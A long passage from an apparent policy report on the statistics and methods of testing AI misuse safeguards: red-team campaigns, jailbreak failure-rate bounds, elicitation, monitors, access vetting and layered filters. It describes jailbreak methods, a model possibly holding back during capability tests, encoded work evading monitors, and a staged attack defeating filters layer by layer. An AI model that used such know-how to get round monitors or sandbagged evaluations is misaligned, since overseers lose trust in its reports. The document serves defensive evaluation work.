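Results might differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only Opus 4.6 work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. When a jailbreak used encoded text, they told the model to keep its work encoded, but it did so only some of the time, so a monitor would probably have caught it. A skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks to agents and lose less performance.

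Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't count on a jailbreak causing any loss of capability in a safety case unless it has measured that loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence comes from one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. But the advice is sound even if the trend is weaker elsewhere, since a developer that wrongly assumes a large loss will underestimate the risk.

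### When can elicitation stop?

OpenAI's rule is that one round of elicitation sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because tools and methods keep improving after the test. Taken literally, the rule means that elicitation never ends. A critic can always suggest another prompt, another tool or another month of work, so no result could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Each developer would then stop wherever it liked and say that it had done its best.

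OpenAI's framework answers part of this objection. Its tests aim for the high end of what the attackers in its threat model could get out of the model, which is less than what anyone might ever get. OpenAI also says it accounts for the remaining uncertainty, watches for new techniques and reassesses "as needed". These commitments don't specify when to stop testing, how much to allow for uncertainty or when to test again, but a developer can decide all three before testing starts.

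A testing team can stop when more effort barely raises the model's score. Suppose the team improves its prompts and tools in one-week rounds, and the helpful-only model scores 52, 61, 64, 65 and 65 out of 100. If the rule was to stop after two consecutive rounds that each add less than two points, the team can stop after the fifth. People who weren't involved in the earlier rounds should run the final one, because scores can also level off when a team runs out of ideas. They can also level off because the model is holding back, which needs different tests to detect.

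The developer should then add a margin for whatever the team missed. If it requires the strongest safeguards for a model scoring 80, a margin of 15 points would mean applying them to this model, which scored 65. To choose the margin, the developer could retest one of its older models with today's methods and see how much the score rises. The margin should probably depend on the task, because maximum thinking effort raised Opus 4.6's score by 21 points on the cloning problems but slightly lowered it on laboratory protocols.

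The specification's expiry date and retest triggers should also apply to the elicitation result. This works if the developer can withdraw the model or protect it better when a new test goes badly. A developer that has released the weights can't take them back, so it needs a larger margin from the start.

A developer that already suspects its model is dangerous can skip most of this work. It can assume that the model is dangerous, apply the stronger safeguards and spend the time attacking them instead. It would still need a well-elicited helpful-only model for comparison, but it wouldn't have to prove that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

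### Running a positive control

These steps show that the testers tried hard, but not that their procedure would have found a problem. For that, the developer needs a positive control, such as the older filter in the one-page specification. The developer could also deliberately weaken the current filter, for example by making it less sensitive to one group of topics, and include this version among the real campaigns without telling the testers which is which. Otherwise they might work harder on the version they know they can break.

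A weakness used as a positive control should resemble the ones the developer is worried about. Nearly anyone can break a model with no filter, so success there proves little. Timm and colleagues had a kind of positive control in their comparison of four companies, because the procedure that found no universal jailbreak in two models found hundreds in the other two. This shows that their tools could work, but not that they would have found a subtler flaw in a well-defended model. A developer could use several controls, from an obvious weakness to one that only its best testers should find.

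A developer can check elicitation by testing it on an ability the model is known to have. The developer could use the method of Nikolić and colleagues and train a copy of the model to refuse harmless questions that it can answer. If the original gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the elicitation team gets only 60 right answers from the copy, the team has missed a third of the known ability. The team may well be missing a similar share of the dangerous abilities, so the developer should widen its margin.

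Testing a grader requires examples of real success. When Souly and colleagues collected answers for their human ratings, few of the jailbreaks worked on their three chosen models, so they added a fourth, Dolphin, to get harmful answers. Without enough of these, a grader that failed everything would have seemed accurate. For the biology filter, the developer can mix in correct answers from the helpful-only model, along with copies in which a biologist has changed one essential detail. A good grader should pass the correct answers and fail the altered ones.

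The developer should report how many times it ran each control, how often the procedure succeeded and how long it took, because the success rate affects how much weight to give a failure to break the real filter. If the testers broke the weakened filter in nine of ten campaigns, their failure to break the real one is informative. If they broke the weakened filter in only two of ten, the procedure usually misses that kind of weakness, and the developer should improve the procedure before relying on the result.

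## What does it prove when no test breaks the safeguard?

If none of the 20 campaigns breaks the biology filter, and the same testers broke most of the weakened filters the developer gave them as controls, the filter has met its pass mark. But a filter that breaks in one campaign out of 50 would also pass this test about two times in three, so the developer still has to work out how weak the filter could be.

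### The failure rate that a clean result leaves open

If n independent campaigns each have the same chance p of breaking the filter, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which all n campaigns would fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
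|---|---|
| 1 campaign | 95% |
| 10 campaigns | 26% |
| 20 campaigns | 14% |
| 59 campaigns | 5% |
| 520 prompts | 0.57% |

The 14% figure for the biology filter means that if the true rate were higher than 14%, the chance of a clean result would have been less than one in 20. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 14%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* and use it to plan trials. One cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

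For larger trials the bound is close to 3/n, the rule of three that FAR.AI applied to its 1,000 random combinations. Drug-safety specialists use the rule, as regulators require, for side effects that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, adds that interpreting a report of zero harms requires knowing how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The formula accounts only for the number of patients. A thousand unsuccessful low-effort campaigns would give a bound of 0.3%, but only on the success rate of attackers who make similarly little effort.

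A bound of 14% is not very reassuring. If ten attackers as good as the testers each spent 40 hours on the filter, the chance that at least one of them got through could be as high as 78%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns without a successful attack, or 2,360 hours of work, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 such campaigns, or nearly 12,000 hours.

### What counts as one trial

The bound for 520 prompts is far lower than the one for 59 campaigns, but it applies to the chance that a single prompt succeeds, and attackers send many prompts. If each prompt had an independent 0.57% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

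An expert's prompts aren't independent, because he uses each response to choose what to send next. If he starts from a poor idea, he may spend a hundred prompts refining it, while a colleague with a better idea breaks the safeguard on the third. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another trial begins only when a different person, or a program with a different random starting point, starts with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. An expert who sends 10,000 prompts and fails has therefore run one trial, and the upper bound is 95%. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting these prompts as separate trials.

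Campaigns can also depend on one another. If the 20 testers share notes, or all learned the same techniques from the same firm, their campaigns amount to fewer than 20 independent trials. A developer that wants to know how well the filter resists attackers who work together should have teams of testers attack it, and count each team's attempt as one campaign.

In Anthropic's first large test, none of the 183 active testers got satisfactory answers to all ten questions. If each tester counts as an independent campaign, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%. That is a good result, but it still allows for 16 successes among a thousand similar people. The four successes in the later public challenge therefore don't contradict it, even ignoring the differences between the two tests.

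The prompts on a fixed list don't depend on earlier responses, but many may be variations on the same idea. A filter that blocks one version of a role-playing prompt will probably block the next version too. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

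Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 26 templates with 20 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 179 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.7%. If the variants of each template always succeeded or failed together, ρ would be 1, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only 26, and the bound would be 11%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends also reporting a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

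After a clean result, the developer can't estimate ρ from the test, because every prompt had the same outcome. The developer could run the same prompts on an older or weakened filter and see whether the ones that succeed come mostly from a few templates. That wouldn't give the exact correlation for the new filter, but it would be better than assuming zero.

Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out from the card how often a user would have received a harmful response, which is the figure that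 matters for a release.

### Telling a safe system from an unsafe one

The upper bound doesn't account for how good the testers are at breaking weak filters. Kaur includes this by comparing two possibilities, that the system is unsafe and that it is safe. If one campaign succeeds with probability q1 against an unsafe system and q0 against a safe one, then a run of n clean campaigns has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n. This is the probability of the clean result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

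Kaur's examples show why testers need a low success rate against safe systems as well as a high one against unsafe systems. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Success against an unsafe system (q1) | Success against a safe system (q0) | Clean campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
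| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 1 (no change) |

When no test breaks the safeguard, one campaign of the kind in the top row is better evidence than five of the kind where q0 is 85%. If a developer reported only the 90% attack success rate, the two kinds of campaign would look equally good.

A lax grader can record a successful attack 85% of the time even when the system is safe. Testers are then credited with breaking nearly every system, and a failure is mostly a matter of chance. Five clean campaigns in a row would be so unlikely with either kind of system (about one in 100,000 if it is unsafe and one in 13,000 if it is safe) that the developer should first check whether something went wrong with the test.

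To estimate q1, the developer needs a positive control, such as a weakened filter, and the choice of control determines what a clean result can rule out. Suppose testers broke the weakened filter in nine of ten campaigns and would break a safe filter in one of 20. Two clean campaigns against the real filter then reduce the odds that it is as weak as the control, rather than safe, by a factor of 90. But a filter that attackers break in one of ten campaigns may also be unsafe, and all 20 clean campaigns reduce the odds that the real filter is that weak by a factor of only about three. The developer should therefore state how weak a filter must be to count as unsafe, and should not choose the weakness that is easiest to rule out.

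The rate against a safe system is harder to measure, because the developer would need a system it already knows is safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0 when nobody can estimate it. This is cautious because a higher q0 makes a clean result weaker evidence.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In Kaur's example, a test uses 520 prompts, and an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts while a safe one fails on 0.5%. A clean result reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of about 14. One failure also favours safety, reducing those odds by a factor of about seven, because an unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times. By Kaur's formulas, the unsafe rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one failure to count against the system and a clean result to count more strongly in its favour. The comparison also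 applies only to claims about a rate. If the claim is that no novice can find a universal jailbreak, a single one refutes it, since others can copy it.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio from the losses caused by the two mistakes a developer can make. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Counting the loss from delay as 1, the expected loss from releasing is L times the probability that the system is unsafe, and the expected loss from waiting is the probability that it is safe. Releasing is at least as good as waiting if the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds O0, from before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio has to be at most 1/(L·O0).

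If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the developer starts from even odds, the ratio has to be 0.01 or less. The right-hand column below shows how many independent prompts must be run without a failure to reach that ratio, if a "safe" system fails half as often as an unsafe one. The middle column uses a weaker standard, which requires only that an unsafe system have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

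| Failure rate of an unsafe system | Clean prompts needed for the 5% standard | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, the test has to be ten times as large. The same formula applies to campaigns. If an unsafe filter breaks in 10% of campaigns and a safe one in 5%, reaching a ratio of 0.01 takes 86 campaigns without a break, or 3,440 hours at 40 hours each. That is a lot of testing, but it is feasible, since Anthropic's first test took an estimated 4,720 hours.

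An overconfident developer could use the prior odds to avoid testing. If it put the odds that its filter is unsafe at one to 100, the required ratio would be 1, and it could release the filter untested. The developer should therefore base the odds on something outsiders can check, such as how often testers broke similar filters in the past. The UK AI Security Institute's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined, so a prior of even odds is generous to a developer who claims that nobody can find one. A developer could abuse the choice of L in the same way, and that choice depends partly on how much harm the public will accept.

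Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard if an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts, but none is large enough if it fails on 0.1%. Such a system would pass all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, 59% of the time. Detecting still rarer failures would take impractically large sets. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could run. Even a clean result on all of them wouldn't halve the odds that a system is unsafe if an unsafe system would fail on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts.

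The audit shows only whether the test sets are large enough under assumed failure rates, not whether their prompts are good. Two of the eight sets don't measure harmful answers to attacks. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions.

### From test prompts to attackers' prompts

These calculations apply only to prompts or campaigns like the ones in the test. Suppose the filter blocks all of a million English test prompts but doesn't work at all in some other language. An attacker who uses that language will get through every time. The upper bound would still be correct for English prompts, but it would be irrelevant to this attacker, and testing more English prompts wouldn't change that. To draw any conclusion about attackers, the developer has to assume something about how their prompts relate to its own.

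Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another test set to 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those queries come from ordinary users, and a good set of attacks should differ from ordinary use. The test prompts need to be compared with real attackers' prompts instead, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

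*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this problem for models that misbehave only under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If one test prompt in 10,000 meets the condition and the developer runs 5,000 prompts, there is a 61% chance that none of them meets it. The paper proves that nobody can reliably estimate such a model's risk from its answers alone when the expected number of occurrences is this low. A developer would then need other evidence, such as monitoring after release or inspection of the model's internals.

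Testers can do better if they know how their tests differ from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing, based on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The rule limits the chance of stopping too early, even when testers choose tasks in response to earlier results. But testers have to know how much more or less common each kind of task is in real use than in the test. A company can estimate this from its logs for ordinary customers, but not for attackers who have yet to invent their methods.

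The testers in the one-page specification are more skilled than the threat actor and have the same access and time, which makes the necessary assumptions more plausible but doesn't prove them.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, which a developer would fill in for each category of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. It asks for:

- the type of test, what counts as one trial, the exact number of trials and failures, and the number of responses per prompt;
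- the correlation between similar prompts, the effective sample size, and upper bounds with and without the correction;
- the smallest difference in failure rates that the test was meant to detect, chosen in advance, and its chance of detecting it;
- q1 with the control used to measure it, q0 or a limit on it, and the resulting likelihood ratio;
- the required ratio, with the cost ratio and prior odds behind it;
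- how far the test prompts are from those in real use, whether results hold up when testers reword the prompts, and how well new kinds of attack work;
- the strongest claim that the result supports.

In the template's last entry, the developer states whether it suspects that the failure rate is too low for any practical test to measure. If so, Kaur wants the developer to say that a test with no failures can't establish safety in that category, and to name the other evidence it relies on. That would be more honest than adding another thousand prompts to the test. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

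The template would be useful even to a developer that rejected the rest of Kaur's argument. The paper is a preprint, and Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, is its only author. Its mathematics is elementary and, as Kaur acknowledges, goes back to a 1983 article on the rule of three. The sample sizes follow from the formulas, but their relevance depends on the failure rates of real systems, and few estimates of those rates have been published. The method also considers only two fixed failure rates, one safe and one unsafe, but a real filter's rate could lie between them or change after release.

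### Can extrapolation do better?

The rule of three treats every failed attack alike. But a prompt that the model would answer once in a thousand tries is more worrying than one it would answer once in a billion, even if both fail when tried once.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Some of these may be grading errors, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. Still, a test that checks one answer per request can clearly miss many requests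 that the model would sometimes comply with.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues found a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make it comply more often, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers don't. The researchers also found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

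Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate how likely the model is to give the harmful answer to each test query. They then take the ten highest probabilities, see how quickly the probability rises as queries become rarer, and extend the trend. For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10^−6, and the worst in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a trend of this kind.

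Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To save money, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence instead of any useful answer. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

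Jones and colleagues state that these forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas a popular model receives billions. A developer could use the method to estimate how often a large number of people with ordinary, unchanging prompts would get a harmful answer by chance, but not how soon an expert would invent a new jailbreak.

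Other researchers extrapolate the success rate from the number of attempts. On any single prompt, the chance that every independent attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Averaged over many prompts, however, the success rate often approaches 100% much more slowly, along a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to prompts that almost never work. Suppose half the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. On average, 5% succeed on the first attempt, 55% within 100 attempts and 82% within 1,000. Nearly all the easy prompts succeed within the first 100 attempts, so the slow rise afterwards comes from the hard ones. Success rates against Llama 3 8B didn't follow a power law, because every prompt worked within the attempts allowed and there were too few very hard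 ones.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the first 100. To estimate the share of requests that will still resist after N attempts, its formula multiplies the share that have resisted n attempts by (n/N)^α, where α describes how the difficulty varies. If 60% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 24% will still resist after 1,000. The paper's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In the paper's tests against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better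 by the fifteenth.

The predictions depend on an assumed distribution of difficulty, a fixed set of requests, and a fixed attack method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. If no attempt has ever succeeded, the formula can't be used, because α is estimated from the pattern of successes.

The biology filter's clean result has that problem, but the developer has each tester's best score on the 20 questions. If nobody got more than two passing answers, the filter was probably far from breaking. If several testers got 12 or 13, they were close to the cut-off of 14, and a little more time or luck might have been enough to break the filter. The rule of three gives the same 14% bound in both cases. Twenty scores are too few for a reliable forecast, but the developer should publish them next to the bound.

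## What evidence do monitoring, access controls and layered safeguards need?

The biology filter survived all 20 campaigns, but attackers might still break it in up to 14% of campaigns. That figure would worry the developer less if it could spot and cut off attackers who got through, or keep most attackers from getting an account. Monitoring and access limits are meant to do this, but more attacks on the filter provide no evidence that they work, because they rest on different claims. Monitoring can work even if a dangerous answer gets through, as long as someone acts in time, and access limits can work even if the model answers freely, as long as its users are trustworthy.

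*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the governance research group GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely test the model's own safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

### Ten malicious conversations in a million

Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, and in ten of them the user tries to get help with a weapon. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of the conversations, so overall accuracy does not show whether a monitor works. The developer needs to know what share of the ten the monitor catches and what share of the other 999,990 it flags by mistake. The table assumes that the monitor catches nine of the ten and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm.

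| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would keep more than 100 full-time reviewers busy, and only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms will probably start closing alarms quickly, and may close real ones too. A developer therefore has to test the monitor and its reviewers together, at the expected workload.

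Companies can reduce the workload by monitoring in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety testing of the company's most capable broadly released model, describes one such design. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower model then blocks any answer it judges dangerous. If the first stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, only 100 false alarms a day remain. But misuse now gets through if either stage misses it, so two stages that each catch 95% of the misuse that reaches them catch only about 90% together. OpenAI uses several classifiers in the first stage and passes a conversation to the second if any of them flags it, which should limit this loss.

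The false-alarm rate has to be measured on real traffic. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with biology requests, and the safeguards let through 95.3% of the benign ones. If they also blocked 4.7% of ordinary conversations, they would block 47,000 harmless conversations a day in the example. The true number is probably far lower, since most people never ask about anything close to pathogens. Anthropic's production filter refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be about 500 conversations a day in the example.

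A count of blocked activity can't replace the rates at which a safeguard catches attackers and flags harmless work. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The safeguards may catch more attackers, but they may also flag more harmless work, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can cause friction for benign users.

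The share of misuse caught is harder to measure, because nobody knows about the attackers the monitor missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations hardly helps. If the monitor missed five of the ten malicious conversations, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing any of them. The developer can instead pay testers to misuse the product through ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted conversations, the true share it catches of that kind of misuse is between 78% and 97%, with 95% confidence.

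OpenAI tests Astra's misuse monitor offline, with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. Experts checked the examples. This is a sensible way to compare versions of a monitor, but the examples are deliberately difficult, so a developer can't use the scores to fill in the table above. The test also doesn't measure how quickly anyone acts on an alarm.

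### From the first alarm to the last answer

Suppose an attacker has four malicious conversations a day, and a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each one. On average, the monitor raises its first alarm at about the third conversation. If reviewers then take three days to close the account, the attacker has another 12 conversations, so he gets most of his help after the first alarm. Shortening the delay to one day would prevent more of these conversations than doubling the monitor's catch rate.

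A monitor with a modest catch rate can therefore be good enough against someone who needs dozens of answers. In the example, an attacker has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten conversations without an alarm. That figure assumes the conversations are independent, but a disguise that hides one conversation from the monitor will probably hide the next. The Frontier Model Forum also says this kind of monitoring is limited by the difficulty of recognising suspicious patterns without flagging benign research.

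The developer should measure the time from the first harmful answer until the attacker can get no more, and publish the slowest times as well as the average. An attacker may well strike on a holiday weekend, when the response is likely to be slower.

A ban also has to last. If the company takes three days to ban an attacker and he needs one day to open a new account, he still has access 75% of the time. If he needs 27 days, because each account requires a new verified identity, he has access only 10% of the time. To measure this, the company can ban its own red-teamers and record how long they take to return, how much they spend, and whether the monitor recognises them. It is harder to ban one attacker when he uses a product that another company has built on the model. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one person instead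 of the whole application. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may have to choose between cutting off many innocent users and letting the attacker continue.

### What an access limit has to prove

A company that restricts access by identity can admit someone it should have refused, or refuse someone with a legitimate use. An identity check that catches 95% of forged documents won't catch attackers who apply under their own names. To stop them, the company has to judge each applicant's purpose, and a good cover story may be enough to pass that review.

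The company can test its screening by hiring people to apply with invented employers and projects. If 59 apply and it rejects them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at which it wrongly accepts similar applicants is 5%. It should also have genuine researchers apply and count how many it rejects.

Vetting applies to the person who opened the account, who may not be the person using it. If a programme has 10,000 users and attackers take over 0.5% of their accounts each year, attackers gain access to 50 accounts a year. The developer therefore needs to estimate how often users lose control of their accounts or share them, and test how soon it notices these cases.

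Anthropic had a problem of this kind in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its offensive cyber abilities. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company had chosen more than 40 technology firms and other institutions to use it. On the day of the announcement, members of a private online group also gained access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later.

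All the press accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which was based on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and told reporters it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. If the account is right, even perfect vetting of the chosen firms would not have kept the group out, because it came in through a contractor, and a monitor that checks for dangerous requests might never have flagged the group, because its requests were harmless. A test of access limits therefore has to include contractors, and the company has to watch for unfamiliar users as well as misuse.

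### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI relied heavily on access limits when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. Two days before the release, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work at first, and that more defenders would get access later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get a version that refuses most such work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run.

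Organisations can apply for Daybreak on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security get only standard access. OpenAI is also restricting high-risk entities and jurisdictions. In principle, these measures address false identities and stolen accounts.

OpenAI published detailed figures on what each group of users can do with Astra. On tasks to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw), Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On cyber red-teaming tasks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

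A thief who took over a Blue account would therefore gain a lot. The 3.5% figure offers limited reassurance, because it measures what the model completes when people ask directly, and a thief could try to jailbreak the model. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and published results that reflect Daybreak Blue access. During that test, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

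Another tier, Daybreak Red, gives approved users models trained specifically for cyber work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that one of these models completed 95% of requests in what appears to be the same advanced test. In November, OpenAI introduced a stronger one, which it describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A vetting mistake does more harm in this tier, so the evidence that vetting works should be stronger.

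OpenAI has published much less about the vetting itself. The safeguards section of Astra's system card doesn't give error rates for identity or purpose checks, how long it takes to detect a stolen account, or how often banned users return. OpenAI did plan to widen access to Astra in phases, in line with the one test its framework suggests for trust-based access. Although outsiders can see how much more an approved user can do, they still can't judge how well OpenAI decides whom to approve.

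OpenAI says the section summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep the checks secret but a weaker one for withholding totals, because an attacker couldn't learn how the applicants got in from a statement such as "two of 60 test applicants got in".

Some approved users are very large organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Human reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of that, so OpenAI must depend on automated monitoring and on NATO's control of its own staff. GovAI recommends that developers add oversight to compensate wherever they relax the model's restrictions for vetted users. For each such customer, a developer could state what it monitors, what the customer monitors, and how both have tested that monitoring.

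### When two layers miss the same attack

Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. Together they miss as few as 0.25% (5% × 5%) only if the second layer is no worse at catching the requests the first missed than at catching harmful requests in general.

Two layers of safeguards usually miss more harmful requests than the product of their separate miss rates suggests, because a well-disguised request may fool both. The combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer also misses. If the first layer misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 60% of those, 3% get past both.

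| Out of 10,000 harmful requests | Independent layers | Second layer misses 60% of the first layer's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the first layer | 500 | 500 |
| Get past both layers | 25 | 300 |
| Combined miss rate | 0.25% | 3% |

In the right-hand column, the second layer still misses 5% of all requests, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the problem. It misses 300 of the 500 requests that got past the first layer, but only 200 of the other 9,500. A developer who multiplied the two layers' 5% miss rates would underestimate the number of requests that get past both by a factor of 12. If a third layer also missed 5% when tested alone, but 60% of the requests that got past the first two, the error would grow to a factor of 144.

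Layers tend to share weaknesses when the same team builds them from the same examples and the same list of forbidden topics. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail independently. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate" them. Separate training should help, but it doesn't show how independent the layers are. To measure that, the developer has to run the same attacks against two layers with blocking turned off, record which attacks each layer catches, and count how many both miss.

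Astra's scores also show why a good result for one part of a system isn't enough to establish how well the whole system works. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests. In SecureBio's test of a complete safeguarded configuration, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. SecureBio used different requests and a different definition of success, and it has noted that some non-refusals are riskier than others. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that the monitors failed, but a reader who saw only the first figure would expect a much better result from the second test.

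### Testing the whole stack

Layers can be weaker against attackers than even their joint miss rate suggests. *STACK* (2025), a paper on pipelines that combine a model with filters, showed that an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can defeat the layers one after another. The paper introduced this staged attack after the best conventional attack tested had failed against one of the filters.

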